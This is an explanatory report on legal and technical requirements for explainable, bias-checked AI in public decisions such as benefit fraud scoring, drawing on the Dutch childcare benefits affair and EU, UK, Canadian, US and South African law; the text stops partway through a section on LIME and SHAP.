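# Explainability and bias mitigation requirements for AI used in high-stakes public decisions

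## How officials use scores and recommendations, and where explanation and bias come in

Public bodies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who waits for trial in jail, which families a child protection worker visits and whose visa application gets a closer look. In many of these settings, the software gives an official a score, flag, ranking, summary or recommendation, and the official makes the decision. This software is called a decision-support system. The reviewer is the official who receives its output and can accept or override it, and the affected person is the person the decision is about.

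Explainability requirements oblige a public body to explain the system's output in terms that people can follow. Bias mitigation requirements oblige it to check whether the system disadvantages some groups, above all those that share a protected characteristic (a trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination), and to reduce any unfair difference. Laws increasingly impose both duties, usually alongside a duty to keep a person in charge of the decision. This combination relies on the empirical assumption that an official who can see the reasons for a score will notice when it is wrong or unfair.

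### Kinds of system in use

The simplest systems are points tables, in which a few facts about a person each add points to a total. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used one between 2012 and 2023 to select students for checks on their grants. It scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. A points table is an interpretable model, meaning a person can follow how it reaches its output. Even so, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO's table contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and that the problem went unnoticed for more than ten years.

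A regression score also adds up weighted inputs, but a statistical procedure chooses the weights by fitting them to past cases. In machine-learned risk models, the effect of one input can also depend on the others. Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with a machine-learned model, which journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained after months of negotiation. When a model is too complicated to read, developers can use a separate method to generate an after-the-fact explanation of a single output. Some tools don't make predictions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes how caseworkers in one Dutch city assess welfare eligibility with Avola, a program that encodes the written rules of benefit law.

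Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to generate text, are the most recent addition. An office can use one to summarize a case file or draft a recommendation. There may be no score or threshold to inspect, and a summary can omit a decisive fact without any sign that it is missing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input to such a model leads to a particular output. A language model can generate reasons for its recommendation, but they may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

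### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Demands for explanation and bias checks grew after the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Some had to repay everything they had received because of a missing signature. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and a risk model that the authority adopted in 2013 treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Amnesty called for public registers of algorithms, binding human rights impact assessments and an end to opaque models in fraud detection. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9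 billion on redress, according to the government's answers to the lower house of parliament in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The model accounts for only part of the harm, much of which came from harsh rules and rigid enforcement, however a family had come to the authority's attention. The model selected almost 93,000 childcare and rent benefit claims from just over 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were also recognised victims, according to a government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The study found no sign that staff handled these claims more harshly than claims selected by other routes, though one of its two comparison groups proved unsuitable.

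### The path of one claim

Ana, an invented claimant, moved to the country two years ago, cleans a hospital at night, raises two children alone and is applying for help with childcare fees. Her claim is entirely correct. The office that receives it works much as the Dutch one did, so the other details of this example can come from the real Dutch model.

The process starts before Ana applies, with old claims that the office has marked correct or incorrect. These marks, called labels, are used with the claims to build the model. If officials examined one group more closely than another, they will have found more mistakes in that group, even if both groups make mistakes equally often. Amnesty International reports that Dutch officials, working outside the model, investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of that nationality. A label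 can also differ from what officials want to predict. The child protection score in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, predicts placement in foster care, which is narrower than the risk of maltreatment. An auditor needs an account of where the labels came from, which an explanation of Ana's own score will not contain.

The Dutch model used several dozen inputs, including the distance between home and childcare, whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, and the time since the state had activated the applicant's citizen service number. The last of these is a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. An official analysis from April 2022, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, found that the median time since activation was two years among the childcare claimants the model selected and 28 years among all childcare claimants.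 People without Dutch nationality made up 21% of the selected group and 4% of all claimants. Removing the citizenship input would probably have left much of the same information in the model.

Ana's claim resembles past claims labelled "incorrect" because she registered recently, has no partner, uses many hours of childcare and lives far from the childcare centre. The model gives her claim a score of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means an 84% chance of a mistake only if somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes.

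In Ana's office, claims that score above a threshold of 0.8 go to a reviewer. The Dutch office used the same threshold. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in its July 2020 investigation report that staff in principle checked every claim above 0.8, then added the highest-scoring claims below it. The number of manual checks also depended on how many staff were free. A threshold therefore partly reflects staffing, and whoever sets it also determines how many correct claims will come under suspicion.

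Reviewers in the Dutch office could see that a claim was suspect but not which indicators had produced its score. Suppose Ana's reviewer can see that distance raised her score. The reviewer might check a map, find that the childcare centre is next door to the hospital where she works, and clear the claim. Officials are shown explanations in the hope that they will catch mistakes like this. But the same explanation could also do harm if a busy reviewer accepts "lives far from the childcare centre" as a good reason for suspicion and doesn't open the file.

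In the Dutch system, staff always decided entitlement, and bias can enter at that stage too, through a reviewer's prejudice or through the rules. When the rules attach a heavy penalty to a small mistake, a group that officials check more often will also receive heavy penalties more often. If the reviewer cuts Ana's benefit, she needs to know from the letter which fact the office doubts, which document would settle the doubt, and where and by when she can object. A risk score in the letter would not help her with any of this.

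The Dutch office kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect claims to its model. If Ana's office adds its mistaken decision about her in the same way, the next version of its model will tend to give people like her higher scores. The 2022 analysis recommended random samples or control groups, which would give an office some labelled examples chosen independently of the model.

### Four audiences for an explanation

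The reviewer has to judge whether to trust the output in each case. Two things can help: knowing which inputs moved the score, so the reviewer can compare them with the file, and knowing how often flags of this kind are wrong. Feature attribution, a common explanation format, assigns each input a contribution to the score.

Ana, the affected person, wants to know why the office cut her benefit and how to contest it. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, the system would not have flagged her if her childcare centre had been closer to home. This explains the flag but not the legal ground for the cut, and people who do not know the ground may never object. The Dutch model selected almost 93,000 claims, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them, but the selected claims led to only 3,700 objections and 334 court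 appeals. The low number could mean that most cuts were right or that people had nothing specific to dispute, and the counts alone do not show which.

Auditors examine how the whole system behaves. Nobody could have found the gap between 21% and 4% by reading files one at a time, even with a good explanation of the score in each file. Auditors need outcomes by group, but they often can't get those data under privacy law. For the first audit of DUO's points table, the auditors relied on aggregated figures on students' origins from the national statistics office.

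Courts ask whether the reasons for a decision were lawful, so an accurate explanation can count against the officials who give it. If an applicant's score is high because they are not a citizen, that explanation may be evidence of discrimination. A Dutch court halted SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. A US case forced the disclosure of a benefits algorithm, which was found to be unconstitutional and "arbitrary". Both cases appear in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes another US dispute, in which the claimants' lawyers learned through court-ordered disclosure that an algorithm had allotted too few hours of care and had ignored specific medical conditions. The state later replaced the algorithm.

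An explanation that serves one of these audiences can fail the others. A feature attribution for Ana's score may help her reviewer, but it doesn't give her grounds for appeal, provide an auditor with information about other claimants, or give a court a legal basis for the decision. Public algorithm registers, in which governments list and describe the systems they use, have a similar problem. De Troya and colleagues note that Rotterdam's Court of Auditors found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. They also held workshops on the Avola tool with eight participants, drawn from municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups. The participants identified hazards that the register did not reveal, including that people might be unable to contest a wrongful decision. The workshops show that a detailed public entry can leave such gaps, but they were too small to show how common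 the gaps are.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Ana's flag was a mistake. To see how often a system makes such mistakes, analysts use a confusion matrix, which sorts every case by what the system predicted and what was true. Here is one for an invented office with 1,000 claims, 100 of which contain an error.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
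| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system catches 90 of the 100 wrong claims, but it also flags 90 people who did nothing wrong. How bad that sounds depends on which group they are compared with. They make up 10% of the 900 people with correct claims (the false positive rate), 50% of the 180 people flagged (the false discovery rate), and 9% of all 1,000 claimants (the false positive share). An office could truthfully announce that it flags only one in ten people with correct claims, even though half of the flagged files its reviewers open belong to people who did nothing wrong.

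The share of flags that are mistaken depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of a group for whom the predicted thing is true. The base rate in this example is 10%. If only 10 claims in 1,000 were wrong and the system's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 9 wrong claims and 99 correct ones, so 11 in 12 flags would be mistaken. Measures of bias compare rates like these between groups, and a system can look biased on one rate but not on another.

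### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

A reviewer can over-rely on this system by accepting wrong advice, such as the flag on Ana's claim, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that automation research has treated these as opposite failures, called misuse and disuse, since the 1990s. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

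The number of overrides alone cannot show whether reviewers can tell wrong flags from correct ones. In a hypothetical office where 90 of 180 flags are wrong, a perfect reviewer would override those 90. A reviewer who decided each case by coin toss would also override about 90, but would clear about 45 incorrect claims and penalise about 45 honest people. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests must measure both how often people catch AI errors and how often they leave correct output alone. An explanation that only made reviewers trust the AI more would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so a study that measured only one of these would report a clear success or failure.

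Reliance is even harder to measure when the reviewer and the system agree. A reviewer who would have rejected Ana's claim without the flag has still made an error, but the flag did not cause it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only when a person's initial answer differs from the advice, based on whether the person then switches. Experimenters can ask for an initial answer, but in an office the flag often arrives with the file, so there is no record of an earlier judgment.

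One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. It can affect even people who don't want to hand over responsibility. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets also push officials from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. He adds that in his own research, tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance over time, and that users then missed even obvious errors. This is an opinion article and gives no figures, but the concern applies directly to language models that give an official a finished recommendation. If the office approves unflagged claims automatically, as the Dutch one did with low-risk claims, even a vigilant reviewer never sees the 10 wrong claims that the system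 missed.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Statutes and judgments establish what a public body owes the people it makes decisions about, but not whether fulfilling that duty changes any decision. Mathematical results establish what is possible under stated assumptions, such as whether a system can satisfy two definitions of fairness at once. In computational tests, researchers run methods on data without human participants. These tests can measure an explanation's faithfulness (how closely it matches what the model did) or how far a technique narrows a gap between groups. They cannot show how a reviewer would respond to the explanation or the technique.

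Researchers need human participants to test whether explanations help people catch wrong advice. In a controlled experiment, they decide at random who sees an explanation and they know which advice is wrong, so they can attribute a difference in errors caught to the explanation. The participants are often members of the public with no caseload and little at stake, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a benefits office. Trials with real officials come closer to actual working conditions, but it is harder to know which decisions were right. If a child protection worker decides against a visit, for example, nobody may ever learn what the visit would have found. Audits of deployed systems can show whom a model selected and whom it wrongly flagged, across hundreds of thousands of people in DUO's case. They rarely include a comparison group of officials who worked without explanations,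 so they are better at finding unfair outcomes than at showing whether an explanation would have prevented them.

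## What the law requires of explanations, bias checks and human review

In the European Union, a benefits office like Ana's must follow several bodies of law. The AI Act regulates the AI system, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the use of her personal data, and equality law forbids discrimination whether or not the office uses software. The AI Act has the most detailed rules on explanation, bias and human review. It entered into force in August 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these rules, so they do not apply yet.

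### Systems that fall under the EU AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that qualify as high-risk. The list, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes policing, migration and the courts. It does not name child protection, so a score that predicts placement in foster care would have to qualify under another heading.

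The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, treats a system that flags possible fraud as high-risk, even though a flag does not decide eligibility and a human case handler may take over after it. The reason is that flagging exposes a claim to scrutiny, delay or refusal. On this reading, the Act covers Ana's system. The reading is not binding, however, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

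The Commission's examples are more lenient towards some uses of language models. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk. However, a system that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, as long as the case handler is required to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Officials must therefore still do the reading that the summary was meant to save them. Providers that consider their system exempt must still register it in an EU database. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the Commission tried unsuccessfully to remove this duty in the Omnibus.

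Some systems are too simple to count as AI under the Act, which defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer outputs from inputs. Its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. DUO's points table would probably be excluded, even though it contributed to indirect discrimination for years. The GDPR and equality law still apply to such a table.

### Bias checks and the use of sensitive data

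The Act sets separate duties for the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A public body that builds its own model is both. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" against any they find.

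Parts of the article closely match the problems in Ana's case. Providers must consider how they labelled the data and what they assumed it measures, which should reveal any gap between the labels and what officials want to predict. They must also examine especially closely any system whose outputs influence later inputs, as happens in Ana's office.

But Article 10 does not define bias, name a measure of it, or set a limit on differences between groups. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, likewise find no specific guidance in the Act on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. Because Article 10 is about data, it also does not directly cover bias that enters later, through a threshold that an office sets to match its staffing or through a reviewer's prejudice.

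Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU formally references them. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, describes a planned standard on bias whose scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final text relies on that definition, the organisations under scrutiny will have a large say in what counts as bias.

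Checking whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to it. The GDPR generally forbids processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion and other "special categories". The original AI Act made an exception for bias detection, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. Its recitals give the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, where bias can shut certain groups out of public services.

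An organisation can use sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must secure the data, prevent other parties from gaining access, delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. An office that wanted to link ethnic origin to individual files might have to explain why aggregated figures, like those DUO's auditors used, would not be enough. The ban on access by other parties could also complicate an external audit. Article 4a permits deployers to use sensitive data under these conditions, but it expressly does not oblige them to look for bias.

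### What a reviewer must be able to understand

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. The instructions must describe the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and its capacity to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider whose system generates no explanations could argue that it has no such capacity to describe.

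The article does not prescribe a format for explanations or a test of their faithfulness. It requires accuracy figures but does not specify the metric, so a provider could report a low false positive rate and omit the false discovery rate, which would be much more useful to someone reviewing a flagged file.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though a reviewer who is aware of it might still accept the flag on Ana's claim. The article does not set a proportion of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires two people to confirm a result separately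 only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, and national law can waive this for policing and migration.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they argue that the Act assigns responsibility for it awkwardly. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office. A software company cannot control how many files a benefits office gives each reviewer in a day. If reviewers approve wrong flags, the company can cite the warnings it gave, while the office can blame the software's design.

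Compliance with Article 14 is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. An inspector can quickly confirm that an override button works, but checking whether reviewers press it in the right cases would require an experiment in which a group of reviewers, working under normal conditions, decides cases with known answers. The European standard on human oversight, still a draft in September 2026, is unlikely to specify such an experiment for welfare offices, since DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) describes the standard as not specific to any sector.

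### Duties of the public body

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's rights, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

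The article does not set a minimum review time per case or require an office to record how often its reviewers override the system and how often those overrides are correct. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. An office that kept logs for only six months would have little to show an auditor investigating a problem as old as DUO's.

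A separate duty on training already applies, though the Omnibus weakened it. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. They must now "take measures to support" AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will go further by requiring the people who do the oversight to be competent.

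Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. Article 27 does not require the body to measure error rates by group, publish the assessment, or abandon the system at any set level of risk.

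The Omnibus also made the assessment easier to prepare. Where a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR already covers a point, the office can now refer to it or copy the relevant part, according to the amended paragraphs in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). However, an assessment written for data protection may contain little about reviewers' error rates. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may require more rigorous scrutiny. The Commission has also issued a method for EU-funded researchers. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that it rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and does not allow averaging across rights, so good results on privacy could not offset a serious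 risk of discrimination.

### The affected person's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives Ana her own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Those main elements could be more valuable to Ana than an account of her score, because for a decision to cut a benefit they should include the legal ground.

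The article does not specify whether an explanation must include the score, the inputs that raised it or the usual error rate of such flags, and it sets no deadline. It is also unclear whether a decision is "on the basis of" the output if the flag only sent Ana's file to a reviewer, who then found a separate reason to cut the benefit. EU and national law can make exceptions, and fraud investigators are likely to seek them because they fear claimants will learn to avoid the flag. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would be a sensible test of a meaningful explanation, but the article does not include it.

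### Which of these rules apply in December 2026

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Duty to support staff's AI literacy; permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 on its face, but open to dispute |
| Articles 10, 13, 14, 26 and 27, for new or significantly changed Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for unchanged older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

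The last two rows follow from the amended Articles 111 and 113. If Ana's office puts a system into use in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it has until August 2030 to comply. The recitals extend this grace period to later copies of the same type and model. This gives public bodies a reason to buy systems early and avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the systems fairer.

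Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the third chapter and Article 86 is in the ninth. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, and the grace period for older systems covers the whole Regulation except its outright prohibitions. An office that received a request from Ana today could raise both objections, and she would have a stronger case under the GDPR.

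The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators. The standards remain contentious. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, called for more openness about how standards bodies write them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). There can be no compliance figures until the high-risk duties apply. Even then, each member state will decide how far regulators can fine public authorities.

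### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A contract, a law or the person's explicit consent can justify an exception, with safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Police and prosecutors work under a separate directive.

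Whether Article 22 covers a decision-support system depends on the word "solely". An office could have a person make the decision after seeing the score and argue that Article 22 no longer applied. The Court of Justice limited this argument in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA declined to disclose which data it had weighed and how, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have lacked protection, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to.

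The ruling did not set a percentage. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. In the Dutch childcare system, staff cut or stopped the benefit in most of the selected claims after a manual check. A court might accept that check as genuine review, or it might ask how many of the cuts rested on facts the reviewer had found independently. The German case concerned a private agency and a bank, so applying the ruling to a score and a reviewer within one public office would extend it, though its reasoning about who really decides fits that setting well.

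In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Companies that claim a trade secret must submit the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests case by case.

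The phrase "actually applied" matters for after-the-fact explanations. A plausible, easily understood explanation produced by a separate method fails this part of the test if it does not match the model. The Court did not say how to verify the match.

The more genuine the human review in Ana's office, the less likely she is to have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, since the decision is no longer fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act is useful for these decisions because it does not require full automation. A commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. That seems right for automated decisions, but for claimants whose files pass through a reviewer, Article 86 could be more important than Article 22 once it clearly applies.

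### The United Kingdom, Canada and the United States

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main rule on bias in public systems is the equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty governs how authorities reach decisions and does not guarantee equal outcomes, but courts have given it some force. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using live facial recognition without satisfying itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.

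Central government departments must also publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. This is government policy rather than statute, and departments were slow to follow it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. A record describes a tool in general terms. It does not explain individual decisions and does not have to include error rates by group, although the welfare department has published a fairness assessment of one of its fraud models.

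The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Since the change took effect in February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to automate significant decisions, as long as they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A reviewer who approves every recommendation without examining it should not be enough, but the Act does not specify what a reviewer must do for their involvement to be meaningful. The government can add detail by regulation.

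Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment, even if an official makes the final decision. Before launch, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. It must also test the data and the model for unintended bias. The department must give people a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made, with more detail at higher impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The Directive is an internal policy that binds only the federal administration, so it does not cover the provinces, which run most welfare and child protection.

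In the United States, M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, sets the rules for federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. M-25-21 drops the previous 2024 memorandum's separate requirement to identify and mitigate algorithmic discrimination, although impact assessments must still consider civil rights. It does not cover state agencies, which administer most benefits.

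The federal government has also retreated from the legal theory most relevant to bias in scoring systems. Disparate-impact rules, which resemble Europe's law on indirect discrimination, prohibit practices that disadvantage a group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. An executive order of April 2025 instructed agencies to deprioritise enforcement of these rules. In December 2025 the Department of Justice removed them from its regulations on recipients of federal funding, which include state and local governments. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling had already prevented private individuals from enforcing those regulations in court, so federal agencies were their main enforcers. Disparate-impact claims survive in some areas, such as employment, where the statute itself contains the rule. Elsewhere, a model that scores people by a proxy for group membership is much harder to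 challenge, because there is rarely evidence of intent.

State laws on AI discrimination differ. Since 2024, Connecticut has required assessments to ensure that AI used by its state agencies does not cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

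American courts have sometimes relied on warnings to the reviewer. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing, although neither the judge nor the defendant could see how its developer had weighted the inputs. The report containing the score had to include written cautions, including that studies had raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk. The court assumed that a judge who had read the cautions would give the score its proper weight.

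### Two judgments on public systems

The SyRI judgment of February 2020 shows how a court can act on a system it cannot inspect. SyRI linked government data on matters such as work, tax, benefits and housing to produce reports on people who might be committing fraud. The authorities had targeted poorer neighbourhoods with it. The Dutch state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly so that people could not adapt their behaviour. It also did not automatically notify people when the system produced a report on them.

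The District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque and too hard to check for the intrusion to be proportionate. The court noted the risk that SyRI would discriminate against people with low incomes or a migration background. It did not find that SyRI had done so, but the state had disclosed too little for anyone to rule it out. As in *Bridges*, the public body lost because it could not show that its system was fair. The state did not appeal.

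South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income. People applied online, and the social security agency automatically checked them against government databases and their bank accounts. It rejected people who had received more than R624 that month, even if the money was a loan or came from a relative for someone else's use. Rejected applicants received a short reason, such as that the agency had identified another source of income. On appeal, they could not submit new evidence to show that the agency was wrong.

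In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled for two civil society groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants. It held that the online-only application process, the automated checks, the broad definition of income and the restriction on evidence were unlawful. The government applied for leave to appeal, which under South African law suspends the order unless a court directs otherwise. The rejected applicants had an explanation, and in many cases it probably described accurately what the system had done. But they had no way to use it, and the rule the system applied was itself part of the problem.

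### Factual assumptions in the rules

Legal texts rarely state the facts on which they depend. The rules above rest on several, each of which could turn out to be false:

- An explanation can be both faithful and understandable. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires both at once, and Article 13 of the AI Act needs both if reviewers are to interpret the output correctly. For a complicated model, the two aims may pull against each other.
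- Somebody can measure bias. Article 10, the UK equality duty and Canada's testing requirement presuppose reliable labels, data on who belongs to which group, and a measure that is suitable for the decision.
- Developers can reduce the bias they find without causing comparable harm elsewhere, for example to another group or to the system's accuracy.
- An informed reviewer will catch errors, including unfair ones. This is the premise of Article 14 and of Canada's rule for high-impact decisions, and it matters most for Ana. Experiments have already found that reviewers can miss discrimination.
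- Awareness of automation bias reduces it. Article 14 relies on this when it requires awareness rather than a result, as the Wisconsin court did when it required written cautions.
- The reviewer has the time and freedom to disagree. Article 26 requires authority and support, but an office can grant both on paper and still expect 60 files a day.
- A person who receives an explanation can act on it. Many of the South African applicants could not.

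## Methods of explaining a score, and tests of whether the explanation is true to the model

Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, people must be able to understand an explanation, and it must describe the procedure actually applied to their data. An office can meet both conditions fairly easily if its model is simple enough to read. A more complicated model needs a separate explanation method, and somebody has to check that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent to its reader) and utility (whether it helps the reader achieve a goal). A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time has little chance of noticing.

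### Models that people can read

The calculation in a points table is also the explanation of the score, so it is necessarily true to the model, and a reviewer can check it by hand. A decision list is just as easy to follow, because it is a short series of if-then rules and the first one that fits a person determines the output.

Points tables are crude because everyone in the same band, such as an age group, gets the same points. Additive models replace the fixed points with curves. A common type is the explainable boosting machine, which Amsterdam used for a welfare fraud model. Its score has this form:

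score = base value + f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(months at current address) + …

Each f is a curve that the software learns from past cases. The software builds many small decision trees, each of which uses a single input and corrects a little of the error that earlier trees left. It cycles through the inputs many times, then adds up each input's trees to get that input's curve. It can also add terms for a few pairs of inputs whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

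To explain one person's score, an official reads one number off each curve or pair term. These numbers add up to the score, usually on a log-odds scale, so a contribution of 0.3 does not mean 30 percentage points. Forty curves are much harder to understand than a table with five rows. When two inputs carry similar information, such as time since registration and time at the current address, how credit is divided between their curves is partly arbitrary.

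### Feature attribution with LIME and Shapley values

LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, can explain any model without access to its internal workings. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe how both fit a simple model to the real one in the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of a person's data, runs them through the model, and gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises:

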